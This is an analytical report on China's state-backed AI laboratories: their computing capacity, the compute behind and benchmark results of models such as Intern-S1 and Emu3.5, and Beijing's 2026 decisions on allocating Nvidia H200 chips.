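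C2NET is part of a larger plan for a national computing network, which the NDRC began building in 2021, partly to move work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheaper land and electricity. Gao described the network's progress at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (Webull, 2026, machine translation). The first of three stages is to record the country's computing resources, and 70 per cent of them are already in a single database that updates in real time. The National Data Administration, the government agency for data policy, uses the database to see how each centre is operating. In the second stage, which Gao expects to take about five years, particular groups of users will be able to share capacity. The third stage, opening the network to the general public, could take ten or twenty years.

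These timescales are much longer than the one Gao gave in his earlier comparison with electricity, when he expected people to buy computing power online "in a few years". The technical connection may be easier than working out how the centres' owners will set prices, send bills and decide whose jobs come first.

Telecom operators, cloud companies, local governments and other owners keep their chips when their computing centres are listed in the database, and the listing does not give Peng Cheng control of the centres. Seventy per cent of China's AI capacity would be about 1,500 EFLOPS, nearly a hundred times the announced size of Cloud Brain III. In August 2026, HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* gave a slightly lower share, reporting that just over 60 per cent of national computing power was under unified monitoring through a system still on trial.

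The laboratory is also building an optical link of about 1,000 kilometres between Shenzhen and Guizhou, a western province with many data centres. The link's new fibre has four channels in a hair-thin strand and can carry more than four times as much data as before. This should help users in Shenzhen send large amounts of data to Guizhou for processing. But the link can't make the two places behave like one cluster, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, while a single step through LineShine's internal network takes about a microsecond.

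BAAI's contribution to shared computing is FlagOS, open-source software that sits between an AI model and the chip. It includes a library of common mathematical operations and a compiler that translates them into instructions for chips from different makers. Without something like this, engineers have to rewrite parts of a model's code for each type of chip. FlagOS can bring into use Chinese accelerators that would otherwise attract few users, though it adds no computing capacity. BAAI could therefore affect how much useful computing China gets from a fixed number of chips, even if its own clusters are small.

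### What the nominal figures leave out

LineShine's peak speed rises as precision falls, from 2.7 EFLOPS with 64-bit numbers to 11 with 16-bit numbers and about 40 with 8-bit whole numbers. China's planners appear to use 16-bit precision as the standard for measuring AI capacity. Shenzhen's computing plan for 2024–2025, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划*, set a target of 25 EFLOPS of AI capacity at 16-bit precision and separate targets for general computing and supercomputing at higher precision.

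Nvidia's brochures often list the H200's speed as nearly 2,000 teraflops at 16-bit precision. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. Developers seldom use sparsity when training large models, so the comparisons here use the ordinary figure of about 990 teraflops.

Even at the same precision, two chips with equal speeds may not be equally useful, because they can differ in how much memory they have and how fast they move data. *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training a model for text and images with Ascend chips, lists several disadvantages of the cards it describes. They have 64 gigabytes of fast memory, read from it at 1,800 gigabytes per second, and exchange data with each other at only 64 gigabytes per second. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, reads from it at 4,800 gigabytes per second, and exchanges data with neighbouring chips at up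 to 900 gigabytes per second. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so it would fit on two H200s but need four of the Ascend cards, before counting the extra memory needed for training.

The specifications in *MindVL* match the generation before the 910C, so they probably understate what Cloud Brain III can do. The 910C has twice as much memory as that generation, and Huawei's 384-card system connects its cards through a dedicated high-speed network, whose equipment fills four of the system's 16 cabinets.

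Software is a further difficulty because most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, while Ascend chips need Huawei's equivalent, CANN. *MindVL*, which describes a separate training system built for Ascend, reports that simply adapting a CUDA-based training program is expensive and makes it slower. Peng Cheng has used Huawei's chips since 2019 and has had time to solve many of these problems. Beijing now wants state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, and a laboratory that had to switch from Nvidia at short notice would at first get less from the same nominal capacity.

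Utilisation also varies with the task. LineShine reached 7.9 EFLOPS, or 72 per cent of its nominal speed, in a test that used mostly 16-bit calculations. It reached less than 1 per cent of its 64-bit peak in another test that depends mainly on moving data. Real training runs on large clusters usually fall between these extremes. A cluster can also stand idle for lack of customers. CAICT found that use varied widely among Chinese AI data centres and said there was room for improvement, particularly at those led by local governments or state-owned platforms.

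CAICT's finding covers state-led centres in general, and no confirmed utilisation figure exists for any of the four laboratories. Peng Cheng's many users suggest that Cloud Brain II is busy. But a cluster busy with small jobs may be unavailable for the long, uninterrupted runs that a large model requires.

### The laboratories' share of the national total

China's reported AI computing capacity nearly tripled in a year, from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, according to People's Daily, to 2,185 at the end of June 2026, according to HK01. It was 1,590 at the end of 2025, according to Global Times, and 1,882 by March 2026, according to Chen's *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*.

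At its full announced size, Cloud Brain III would have been 2 per cent of the total in June 2025, 1 per cent at the end of the year and 0.7 per cent in June 2026. If it has fewer than 10,000 cards, its latest share is below 0.4 per cent. Cloud Brain II accounts for about 0.05 per cent.

The unknown clusters could raise the laboratories' share, but probably not by much. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and Zhejiang Lab each also had a 16-EFLOPS machine, the four laboratories would have about 65 EFLOPS, including Peng Cheng's existing systems, or 3 per cent of the June 2026 total. This estimate is deliberately high, since Gao thought one machine of this size might be the largest in the world when he announced it. A combined share of around 1 per cent is more likely, but that is a rough judgement and excludes rented capacity.

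The national total calls for caution too. The supercomputing expert Jack Dongarra told the South China Morning Post that such AI figures are usually higher than measures of general computing, according to Chen. The total also combines chips of very different quality, many of them in centres too small to train a large model. The laboratories' share of the clusters that can train one may therefore be larger than 1 per cent. China had 42 clusters with at least 10,000 cards at the end of 2025. A complete Cloud Brain III would be in this group, and would be one of the larger clusters if most of the others were close to the minimum.

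Some other big machines also serve public research. A cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made cards in Zhengzhou, part of a national supercomputing network, now handles more than 300 kinds of task in 26 fields, including new materials, drug discovery and AI. With this cluster and LineShine, Beijing can support state science without sending chips to any of the four laboratories.

Even a company that is not among China's biggest cloud providers can have more capacity than Peng Cheng. SenseTime, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's early partner, has 40.4 EFLOPS, according to one of its managers in HK01's *中國算力崛起．二｜每秒5000P的算力*. That is two and a half times the announced size of Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain III. The manager did not give the precision, and a company that sells computing power has an incentive to report a large number. If the figure is for 8-bit calculations, SenseTime would still have about 20 EFLOPS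 at 16-bit precision.

Alibaba certainly has much more capacity, although the total is unconfirmed. One data centre that it opened with China Telecom in Guangdong has 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips, according to Quartz (2026). Spending is a better guide to its scale. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year. That is about 24 times the 5.31 billion yuan for laboratories and research platforms in Shenzhen's 2026 science budget. Both sums cover more than chips, and Alibaba's includes buildings and networks, some of them abroad.

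Without a cap, the laboratories' share will probably continue to fall. HK01 reports that an official at a research centre under the NDRC expects the national computing network to attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mostly from outside government budgets. The national total almost tripled in the year to June 2026. To keep even a 1 per cent share, the laboratories would have needed to add about 14 EFLOPS that year, nearly the capacity of another Cloud Brain III.

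## What models and tools have they produced, compared with commercial developers?

In 2021 BAAI and Peng Cheng built some of the world's largest language models. Companies now lead in general-purpose models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to them of the four laboratories. By its own measurements, its newest model roughly matches DeepSeek V4 Pro on general tests and beats the commercial models on several scientific ones. However, the laboratory has built on models that Alibaba had already trained, and Alibaba did most of the computing behind at least two of its recent releases.

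### The large models of 2021 to 2023

BAAI's Wu Dao 2.0, presented in June 2021, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. The comparison was misleading because Wu Dao 2.0 was a "mixture of experts", a network that contains many separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The compute needed for training depends mostly on the parameters each token passes through, called active parameters. There are no confirmed figures for Wu Dao 2.0's active parameters or training tokens, so it may have needed less compute than GPT-3. BAAI's team reportedly trained it partly on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer.

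In April 2021, Peng Cheng and Huawei released PanGu-α, a model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active. They trained it on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips with about 40 billion tokens of Chinese text, compared with 300 billion tokens for GPT-3. Later that year, Baidu and Peng Cheng produced ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 260 billion parameters, using Baidu's Nvidia chips and the laboratory's Ascend cluster.

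Peng Cheng followed in 2023 with PengCheng Mind, another 200-billion-parameter model, trained on Cloud Brain II. By then Chinese companies were releasing new language models every few weeks, and PengCheng Mind attracted much less attention than PanGu-α had. Its training total is unconfirmed, and so is whether Peng Cheng has built a newer large language model.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern models

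The laboratory launched Intern-S1 at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, according to TMTPost's *Shanghai AI Lab Releases and Open-Sources the First Multimodal Foundation Model* (2025). The model has 241 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active. Most of the 241 billion come from Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model that anyone can download. The laboratory added a 6-billion-parameter component for images and another component for series of measurements, such as earthquake signals.

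It then continued the pre-training with 5 trillion tokens of text, more than half of it scientific, according to the technical report *Intern-S1* (2025). Scientific text is rare on the web, so the researchers had a large language model label sample pages and used the labels to train small filters that needed little computing power. The filters raised the share of useful pages in the selected data from about 2 per cent to 50 per cent. To save computing power on scientific papers, the researchers used a simple program to read most pages and a more accurate AI model, about 20 times slower, for only the 3 to 5 per cent with many equations and symbols.

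Intern-S1-Pro followed on 4 February 2026. The laboratory describes it as the largest open scientific model of its kind, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). It has a trillion parameters, but each token uses only eight of its 512 experts, or about 22 billion parameters.

The laboratory made Intern-S1-Pro by adding experts to Intern-S1 and training the result on another 6 trillion tokens. In a large mixture of experts, some chips can receive too much work while others wait. The researchers therefore divided the experts into eight groups on different chips and made each token use one expert from every group. This kept the loss in training efficiency to about 20 per cent, although the model is four times the size of Intern-S1, according to the technical report *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026).

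The newest model is Intern-S2-Preview. In *Intern-S2-Preview*, Bai, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it as designed to carry out scientific work as well as answer questions. The main version has 397 billion parameters. A smaller one has 35 billion, of which 3 billion are active, according to InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview Deployment Guide*. After pre-training, the laboratory used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. Many of the tasks require the model to write and run software.

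Intern-S2-Preview probably also began as an Alibaba model, although its technical report does not name the base model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 includes models of the same two sizes, 397 billion and 35 billion parameters. Both families use Gated DeltaNet, a fairly new type of layer for processing long texts. If Qwen3.5 is the base, the laboratory set aside its own trillion-parameter model after six months and started again from a newer commercial one.

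The laboratory has not said which chips it used for these models. Intern-S1's training software included FlashAttention-3, which was written for Nvidia's H100 generation, so that model almost certainly ran on Nvidia chips. Intern-S1-Pro's release announcement, *Towards AI4S 2.0*, claims full adaptation to Huawei's Ascend chips and some joint work with Muxi, another Chinese chip designer, but does not name the cluster that trained the model. The model's reinforcement learning used 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Huawei's 910C does not support directly, so at least that part may have run on Nvidia chips.

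### BAAI's Emu series and Zhejiang Lab's science models

BAAI now concentrates on models that combine text, images and video. Emu3, from 2024, has 8 billion parameters. It converts all three into tokens and learns to predict the next token, so the same network can describe a picture or generate one. Emu3.5 followed in October 2025 with 34 billion parameters and more than 10 trillion training tokens, mostly frames and transcripts from internet videos. BAAI reports that Emu3.5 matches Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at creating and editing pictures. This is BAAI's own result, and it is little help in judging how Emu3.5 would compare with DeepSeek or Kimi at writing software.

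Zhejiang Lab makes models for particular sciences. GeoGPT helps earth scientists search and analyse research, and its open versions are adapted from Meta and Alibaba models of about 70 billion parameters. In 2025 the laboratory also announced 021, a model for several scientific fields. The hardware and total computing power used to train GeoGPT and 021 are unconfirmed.

### How much compute went into training

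The rule of six operations per active parameter per token makes it possible to compare some of these models. PanGu-α used all 200 billion parameters for each of its 40 billion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^10) = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

The laboratory's own training of Intern-S1 involved 28 billion active parameters and 5 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.8 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-235B, with 22 billion active parameters, on 36 trillion tokens:

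6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Alibaba therefore did nearly six times as much computing for Intern-S1 as the laboratory did. The true ratio is probably closer to seven, because the image component accounts for about 6 billion of the active parameters and was not used during training on text.

| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
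|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α (2021) | Peng Cheng and Huawei | 200 billion | About 40 billion | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | Alibaba | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Intern-S1 (2025), added training | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 28 billion | 5 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Emu3.5 (2025) | BAAI | 34 billion | More than 10 trillion | More than 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Intern-S1-Pro (2026), added training | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 22 billion | 6 trillion | 7.9 × 10^23 |
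| GLM-5 (2026) | Zhipu | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |

Training Intern-S1-Pro took about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to train Qwen3 and Intern-S1. That is close to the figure for GLM-5, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory supplied only a quarter of the compute for Intern-S1-Pro.

A cluster of 1 EFLOPS at 40 per cent utilisation could have carried out the laboratory's part of Intern-S1 in about 24 days, but would have needed 137 days to repeat Alibaba's part. BAAI's Emu3.5 would have taken the same cluster about two months. BAAI must therefore have had access to substantial computing power, though the size of its clusters is unconfirmed.

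The rule covers one successful training run, so it leaves out failed runs, small trial models, and the compute used to prepare data. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory had other AI models write roughly 270 billion tokens of picture descriptions for Intern-S1-Pro. The rule also underestimates the compute needed to process very long texts, because a model has to compare each token with many earlier ones.

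Reinforcement learning is another omission, and it is growing. For Intern-S2-Preview, the laboratory collected 8,192 answers at a time, each up to 65,536 tokens long. If the model has 17 billion active parameters, like Qwen3.5, generating the longest possible batch and learning from it would take about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. A thousand such batches would take less than a tenth of the compute used for Intern-S1's added pre-training. But generating answers uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does, so it can take a larger share of chip time than of operations.

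A model trained with less compute can still be as good as one trained with more, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations and a model can learn from another's answers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trained Intern-S2-Preview partly on selected answers from Intern-S1-Pro and from other developers' leading open models. Any estimate of the compute used for Intern-S2-Preview excludes the compute behind those models.

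### General ability

*Intern-S2-Preview* contains the most recent comparison with Chinese commercial models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory reported all the scores below itself, including those for its competitors. It ran most of the tests and took some Terminal-Bench results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Intern-S2-Preview | Qwen3.5-397B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2.7-Code | GLM-5.2 |
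|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | | | | | |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 89.8 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (facts) | 69.9 | 54.8 | 46.6 | 38.6 | 37.9 |
| HMMT-2026 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 87.9 | 91.8 | 90.3 | 92.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 61.6 | 43.6 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 62.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 67.4 | 51.3 | 64.0 | 66.3 | 77.9 |
| WildClawBench (long tasks with tools) | 44.7 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 46.9 | 54.2 |
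| **Scientific** | | | | | |
| Biology-Instructions (DNA, RNA, proteins) | 56.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| SciReasoner (several sciences) | 64.0 | 45.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.5 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 49.1 | 46.4 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 52.0 |
| SGI-Bench (stages of research) | 49.4 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| ResearchClawBench (whole projects) | 18.4 | 15.9 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 23.4 |

On these figures, Intern-S2-Preview is slightly better than DeepSeek V4 Pro overall and about equal to Kimi K2.7-Code. GLM-5.2 is better at longer practical tasks, and leads on Terminal-Bench by about nine of the 89 tasks. The best models' mathematics scores are too close to separate them, because the test has only 33 problems and each is worth about three points.

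Several of Intern-S2-Preview's developers helped create WildClawBench, yet GLM-5.2 beat their model on it by almost ten points. This is some evidence that the laboratory did not choose only tests that suited its model. American models remain ahead on many practical tasks. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 on SWE-Bench Pro and 84.6 on Terminal-Bench.

The laboratory appears to have narrowed the gap during 2026. In March, Intern-S1-Pro scored 74.3 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, against 85.0 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *Intern-S1-Pro*. That comparison was also self-reported, and the two technical reports use different programming tests.

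The August comparison leaves out Moonshot's Kimi K3. No confirmed independent ranking tests Intern-S2-Preview alongside Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4, the GLM-5 series and Alibaba's Qwen models under the same conditions. Such a ranking could change the order, because results on practical tasks also depend on the software that gives a model access to files and tools. The claim that the laboratory has caught up with DeepSeek is therefore plausible but unproven.

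### Scientific tasks

The Shanghai AI Laboratory reports its largest leads in specialised science, but these partly reflect training for particular tests. Biology-Instructions is both a collection of training examples and a benchmark, and at least two of its creators have worked on Intern models. Intern-S1-Pro and a specialised biology model were both trained on the collection, which contains the same kind of question as the benchmark. The biology model scored 39.2 on the benchmark and GPT-5.2 only 10.2, although the biology model is certainly not better at science in general.

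Intern-S1-Pro scored 52.5 and beat the specialised model on 17 of the 21 tasks. This is better evidence of the laboratory's skill, because both models were trained on the same underlying data. The result suggests that a large general model can learn a narrow scientific subject better than one built only for that subject. But the researchers had also improved how they presented the examples to Intern-S1-Pro, so size may not explain the whole difference.

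The laboratory's self-reported lead over Google's Gemini on SciReasoner shrank from 40.8 points to 3.6 in five months. In March, the laboratory gave Intern-S1-Pro 55.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 14.7. Five months later, Intern-S2-Preview had 64.0 and the next version of Gemini had 60.4. Gemini's gain of about 46 points seems too large to come from better scientific reasoning alone. In March, the laboratory had tested models without letting them reason at length before answering, and a change in that setting or in the grading may explain much of the gain.

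Intern-S2-Preview loses its lead on tests that resemble a scientist's ordinary work. SciCode tests whether a model can write programs that solve research problems, SGI-Bench covers stages of research such as forming ideas and planning experiments, and ResearchClawBench contains 40 projects based on published papers. GLM-5.2, a general commercial model, beat Intern-S2-Preview on all three, but the laboratory's model still did better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on each.

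Its results with scientific measurements are more distinctive. Most language models receive a long series of numbers as text or as a picture of a graph, which loses detail. Intern-S2-Preview has a separate component that reads up to 300,000 measurements directly and another that predicts the values that follow. On forecasting tasks, it had lower errors than specialised forecasting models in almost every case. The language models in that comparison were older or smaller, such as GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, so they are a poor guide to what the best commercial models of 2026 could do.

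The laboratory has also found a way to add expertise that takes little computing power. It trained a separate model of 4 billion parameters on biology and combined its predictions with those of the large model, whose parameters stayed the same. The average score on Biology-Instructions rose from 56.9 to 60.3, and scores on general tests changed little. A laboratory with few chips could add small models for other subjects in the same way, without retraining its main model each time.

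### Software, models and data that others use

The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes much of the software it writes for its own models. XTuner trains models, LMDeploy runs finished ones, and MinerU turns PDF files into text that a model can learn from. These tools, like the OpenCompass tests, are useful to companies too. DeepSeek, for example, listed LMDeploy among the programs that could run its V3 model.

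*Towards AI4S 2.0* reports that Intern-S1 had passed 410,000 downloads by February 2026, and that nearly 200 research institutions and companies had asked to cooperate. The larger Intern-S1-Pro had about 291,000 downloads in one month, according to InternLM's model page, *Intern-S1-Pro*. Few organisations own enough chips to run this trillion-parameter model, so many of its downloads were probably automatic or repeated.

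Outsiders can adapt Intern-S1-Pro but could not reproduce it. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses how open AI models are, confirms that the model's final parameters are public but found no training code and no information about the sources of the data. XTuner is public, but it is a general training tool and does not provide the full instructions for making Intern-S1-Pro.

BAAI's BGE models, which help search programs find relevant passages of text, are probably its most widely used product. The academy also shared part of WuDaoCorpora, the text collection it had assembled for Wu Dao. WuDaoCorpora supplied much of the Chinese text for GLM-130B, an early Zhipu model that the company released with Tsinghua University in 2022.

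The laboratories gain a great deal from commercial developers in return. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1 on an Alibaba model and used another as one of the tools for writing Intern-S1-Pro's picture descriptions. To keep Intern-S1-Pro's reinforcement learning stable, the researchers built on methods published by several developers, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Moonshot. This exchange depends on companies continuing to publish their models and methods.

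### People from the Wu Dao project

The Wu Dao project brought together about a hundred researchers, many from Tsinghua University, and several of them went on to lead AI companies. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, directed the project. He had co-founded Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, in 2019, a year before Wu Dao began. The project gave Tang and his colleagues experience with much larger models than a university group could normally train.

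Yang Zhilin worked on Wu Dao and founded Moonshot in 2023. He and Tang co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the GLM method, which came partly from BAAI. Leaders of two companies that now compete with the Shanghai AI Laboratory therefore worked together on a publicly funded project.

Liu Zhiyuan, another Tsinghua professor, led Wu Dao's work on Chinese text models. He later co-founded ModelBest, which specialises in models small enough to run on phones and laptops.

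BAAI was only partly responsible for these careers. Tang and Liu were already established researchers, and Yang had studied at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon and started an earlier company. BAAI added money, computing power and a reason for people from different groups to work on one large model. When investors began to offer much more money in 2023, companies could continue that work on a scale that BAAI could not match.

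### Why companies moved ahead

Limited compute largely explains why the Shanghai AI Laboratory does not train large models from scratch. *Intern-S1* says its researchers started from existing models to make better use of their computing resources and to concentrate on science. This saved them most of the work, and it lets the laboratory switch to a better base model whenever a company publishes one, as it probably did for Intern-S2-Preview.

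Compute explains the remaining gap with GLM-5.2 less fully. If Intern-S2-Preview does start from Qwen3.5, the laboratory's added training raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro from 43.6 to 61.6, almost level with GLM-5.2. The laboratory evidently knows how to improve a model after its initial training. It has also made the whole reinforcement-learning process about 1.7 times as fast by having a small model draft several tokens at a time for the large one to check.

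Chinese chips probably held back Peng Cheng more than the others. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a model like PanGu-α should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which for PanGu-α would be 4 trillion tokens. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 2,048 Ascend chips would have needed about 265 days for this, compared with less than three days for the 40 billion tokens that PanGu-α received. A month on the same chips would have allowed roughly ten times as much training as it got. The number of chips was probably not the only difficulty, because the software for Ascend was new and the chips may have run far below 40 per cent utilisation.

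Ascend chips have since become more practical for large models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, a group that includes Huawei reported fully post-training DeepSeek V4 Pro on at least 1,000 910C chips, about a twentieth of the number planned for Cloud Brain III. The result suggests that Peng Cheng could follow the Shanghai AI Laboratory's approach and improve a commercial model on its own cluster. It doesn't prove that Huawei's chips could have trained the model from scratch, because post-training usually takes much less computing than pre-training.

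Having a different mission than companies' explains Zhejiang Lab's specialised models and BAAI's interest in video better than it explains the Shanghai AI Laboratory's position. The Shanghai laboratory puts science first, but it also competes directly with companies on general practical tasks. For Intern-S2-Preview, it drew on public collections containing about 215,000 programming and computer tasks. On such tasks, companies learn every day from millions of customers where their models fail, an advantage that more chips alone would not give a laboratory.

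## Who has Beijing put first when AI chips were scarce?

In 2026 Beijing let only a small number of Nvidia H200s into mainland China, and the known deliveries went almost entirely to large internet companies. None of the four laboratories is among the named recipients. For Chinese-made chips, officials reportedly gave Huawei priority for scarce factory capacity and told data centres with state funding to buy domestic accelerators. Because public bodies and companies have relied partly on different supplies, it is hard to tell which Beijing would favour if both needed the same chips.

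### The H200 approvals, January to August 2026

In December 2025, Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Chinese technology companies ordered more than two million, according to The Straits Times' *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia’s H200*. Two million H200s have a nominal speed of about 2,000 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, more than all the AI computing capacity China reported at the end of that year.

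Chinese officials told companies to stop buying Nvidia's H200 chips for the time being. They wanted to prevent stockpiling and considered requiring H200 buyers to also buy a set share of Chinese chips. In the week of 13 January 2026, they reportedly told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research laboratories, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). The officials said companies should buy the chips only when "necessary" but did not define the word.

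This rule came closest of all the reported H200 rules to putting public research first, but it lasted only about two weeks. In late January, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting China, the government approved a first batch of several hundred thousand chips. Most were for three internet companies, and other firms joined a queue. HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit* names the three as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and puts their combined total at 400,000. Reuters reported days later that DeepSeek also had approval, on conditions the NDRC was still settling.

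These approvals did not lead to deliveries. HotHardware reported, citing one source, that the companies had not placed firm orders because the licences were too restrictive. By May the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had not delivered any H200s under the new arrangement. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The January approvals are therefore good evidence of which companies officials considered first, but not of which companies obtained compute.

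In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other leading developers that they could buy a limited number of H200s after all. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That was less than half the January figure. The chips were for training, and Beijing wanted the companies to put Chinese processors first for inference. Analysts thought the government aimed to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency, as Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?*

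In August, ByteDance and Tencent finally received about 10,000 chips each, Goel wrote in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, citing the Financial Times. A few other technology groups could soon expect shipments of similar size, but the NDRC still had to approve each purchase separately.

Ten thousand H200s provide about 10 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, more than half the full announced size of Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain III. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could complete a training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP in about 17 days, so even each company's small allocation was enough to train a large general-purpose model.

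The United States would have let the companies buy far more, reportedly up to 75,000 to 100,000 chips each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips they were allowed outside the mainland. Companies could use H200s in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, but the city has little spare power or data-centre space. This protected Chinese chipmakers' sales on the mainland while giving developers some access to better hardware.

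### The stockpile in Hong Kong

CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Their combined nominal speed is about 600 EFLOPS, equal to 27 per cent of the AI capacity China reported at the end of June. Several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips over the previous few months, but Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

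Prices in mainland China rose accordingly. By the end of October a seller was asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow. The order would cost more than $35 billion at list price. These companies could evidently pay for many more H200s than Beijing was letting in.

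Later in November, Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said sales of these licensed products to China had reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. At HotHardware's estimated price of $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, that would buy 60,000 to 80,000 H200s, enough to supply six to eight customers with 10,000 each. That number roughly fits the reports of small deliveries to several companies, though some of the chips may have stayed in Hong Kong.

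Kress did not explain the decision. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* links it to Beijing's import restrictions, while CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* points to American scrutiny of Nvidia's business in China after Huang's resignation. Both may have contributed, so the halt is weak evidence that Beijing made any new choice.

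American licensing records give a better idea of who was trying to buy. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published data on applications from Nvidia and AMD. The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved about 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

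| Company | Chips the US approved | H200s that reportedly reached the mainland |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | About 10,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Unconfirmed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Unconfirmed |
| BYD | 4,000 | Unconfirmed |
| ByteDance | Approved, number unconfirmed | About 10,000 |
| DeepSeek | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD had permission to buy a combined 272,000 chips, Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. That leaves about 607,000 for other buyers. No laboratory is known to be among those buyers, but distributors such as Lenovo also had US approval and could have sold to smaller customers.

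Tencent is known to have received about 7 per cent of the chips that Washington had permitted it to buy. Beijing restricted purchases more tightly than Washington did, even for companies it had chosen to supply.

### Whether the laboratories could have bought H200s

Bloomberg reported that the terms Beijing was preparing in January excluded the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises on security grounds. Beijing has published no text of the rule. Versions of Bloomberg's account differ on which agencies were excluded. The Decoder refers to government agencies in general, while a Tom's Hardware article on SoylentNews limits the exclusion to "sensitive" ones.

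A state-owned enterprise (国有企业) is a company that the state owns or controls, such as China Mobile or China Telecom. Public research bodies are usually public institutions (事业单位), a separate legal category, and BAAI is a private non-enterprise unit. Read literally, the ban on state-owned enterprises therefore covers none of the four laboratories. The January exception for university laboratories is also evidence against a general ban on public research, since most leading Chinese universities are public.

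A laboratory could still fall under one of the other exclusions. Chinese officials reportedly feared that H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through American territory so that Washington could collect its share of the revenue. They would have strong reason to worry about this at Peng Cheng, which runs a cyber range and leads development of a national computing network. The Shanghai AI Laboratory might also be considered sensitive if it is a national laboratory. Zhejiang Lab and BAAI seem less likely to be considered sensitive, although officials could treat particular projects differently.

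Peng Cheng and BAAI could hardly have bought H200s because both are on the US Entity List, so their absence from the list of buyers is not evidence of Beijing's preferences. The absence of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab is more informative, if they applied.

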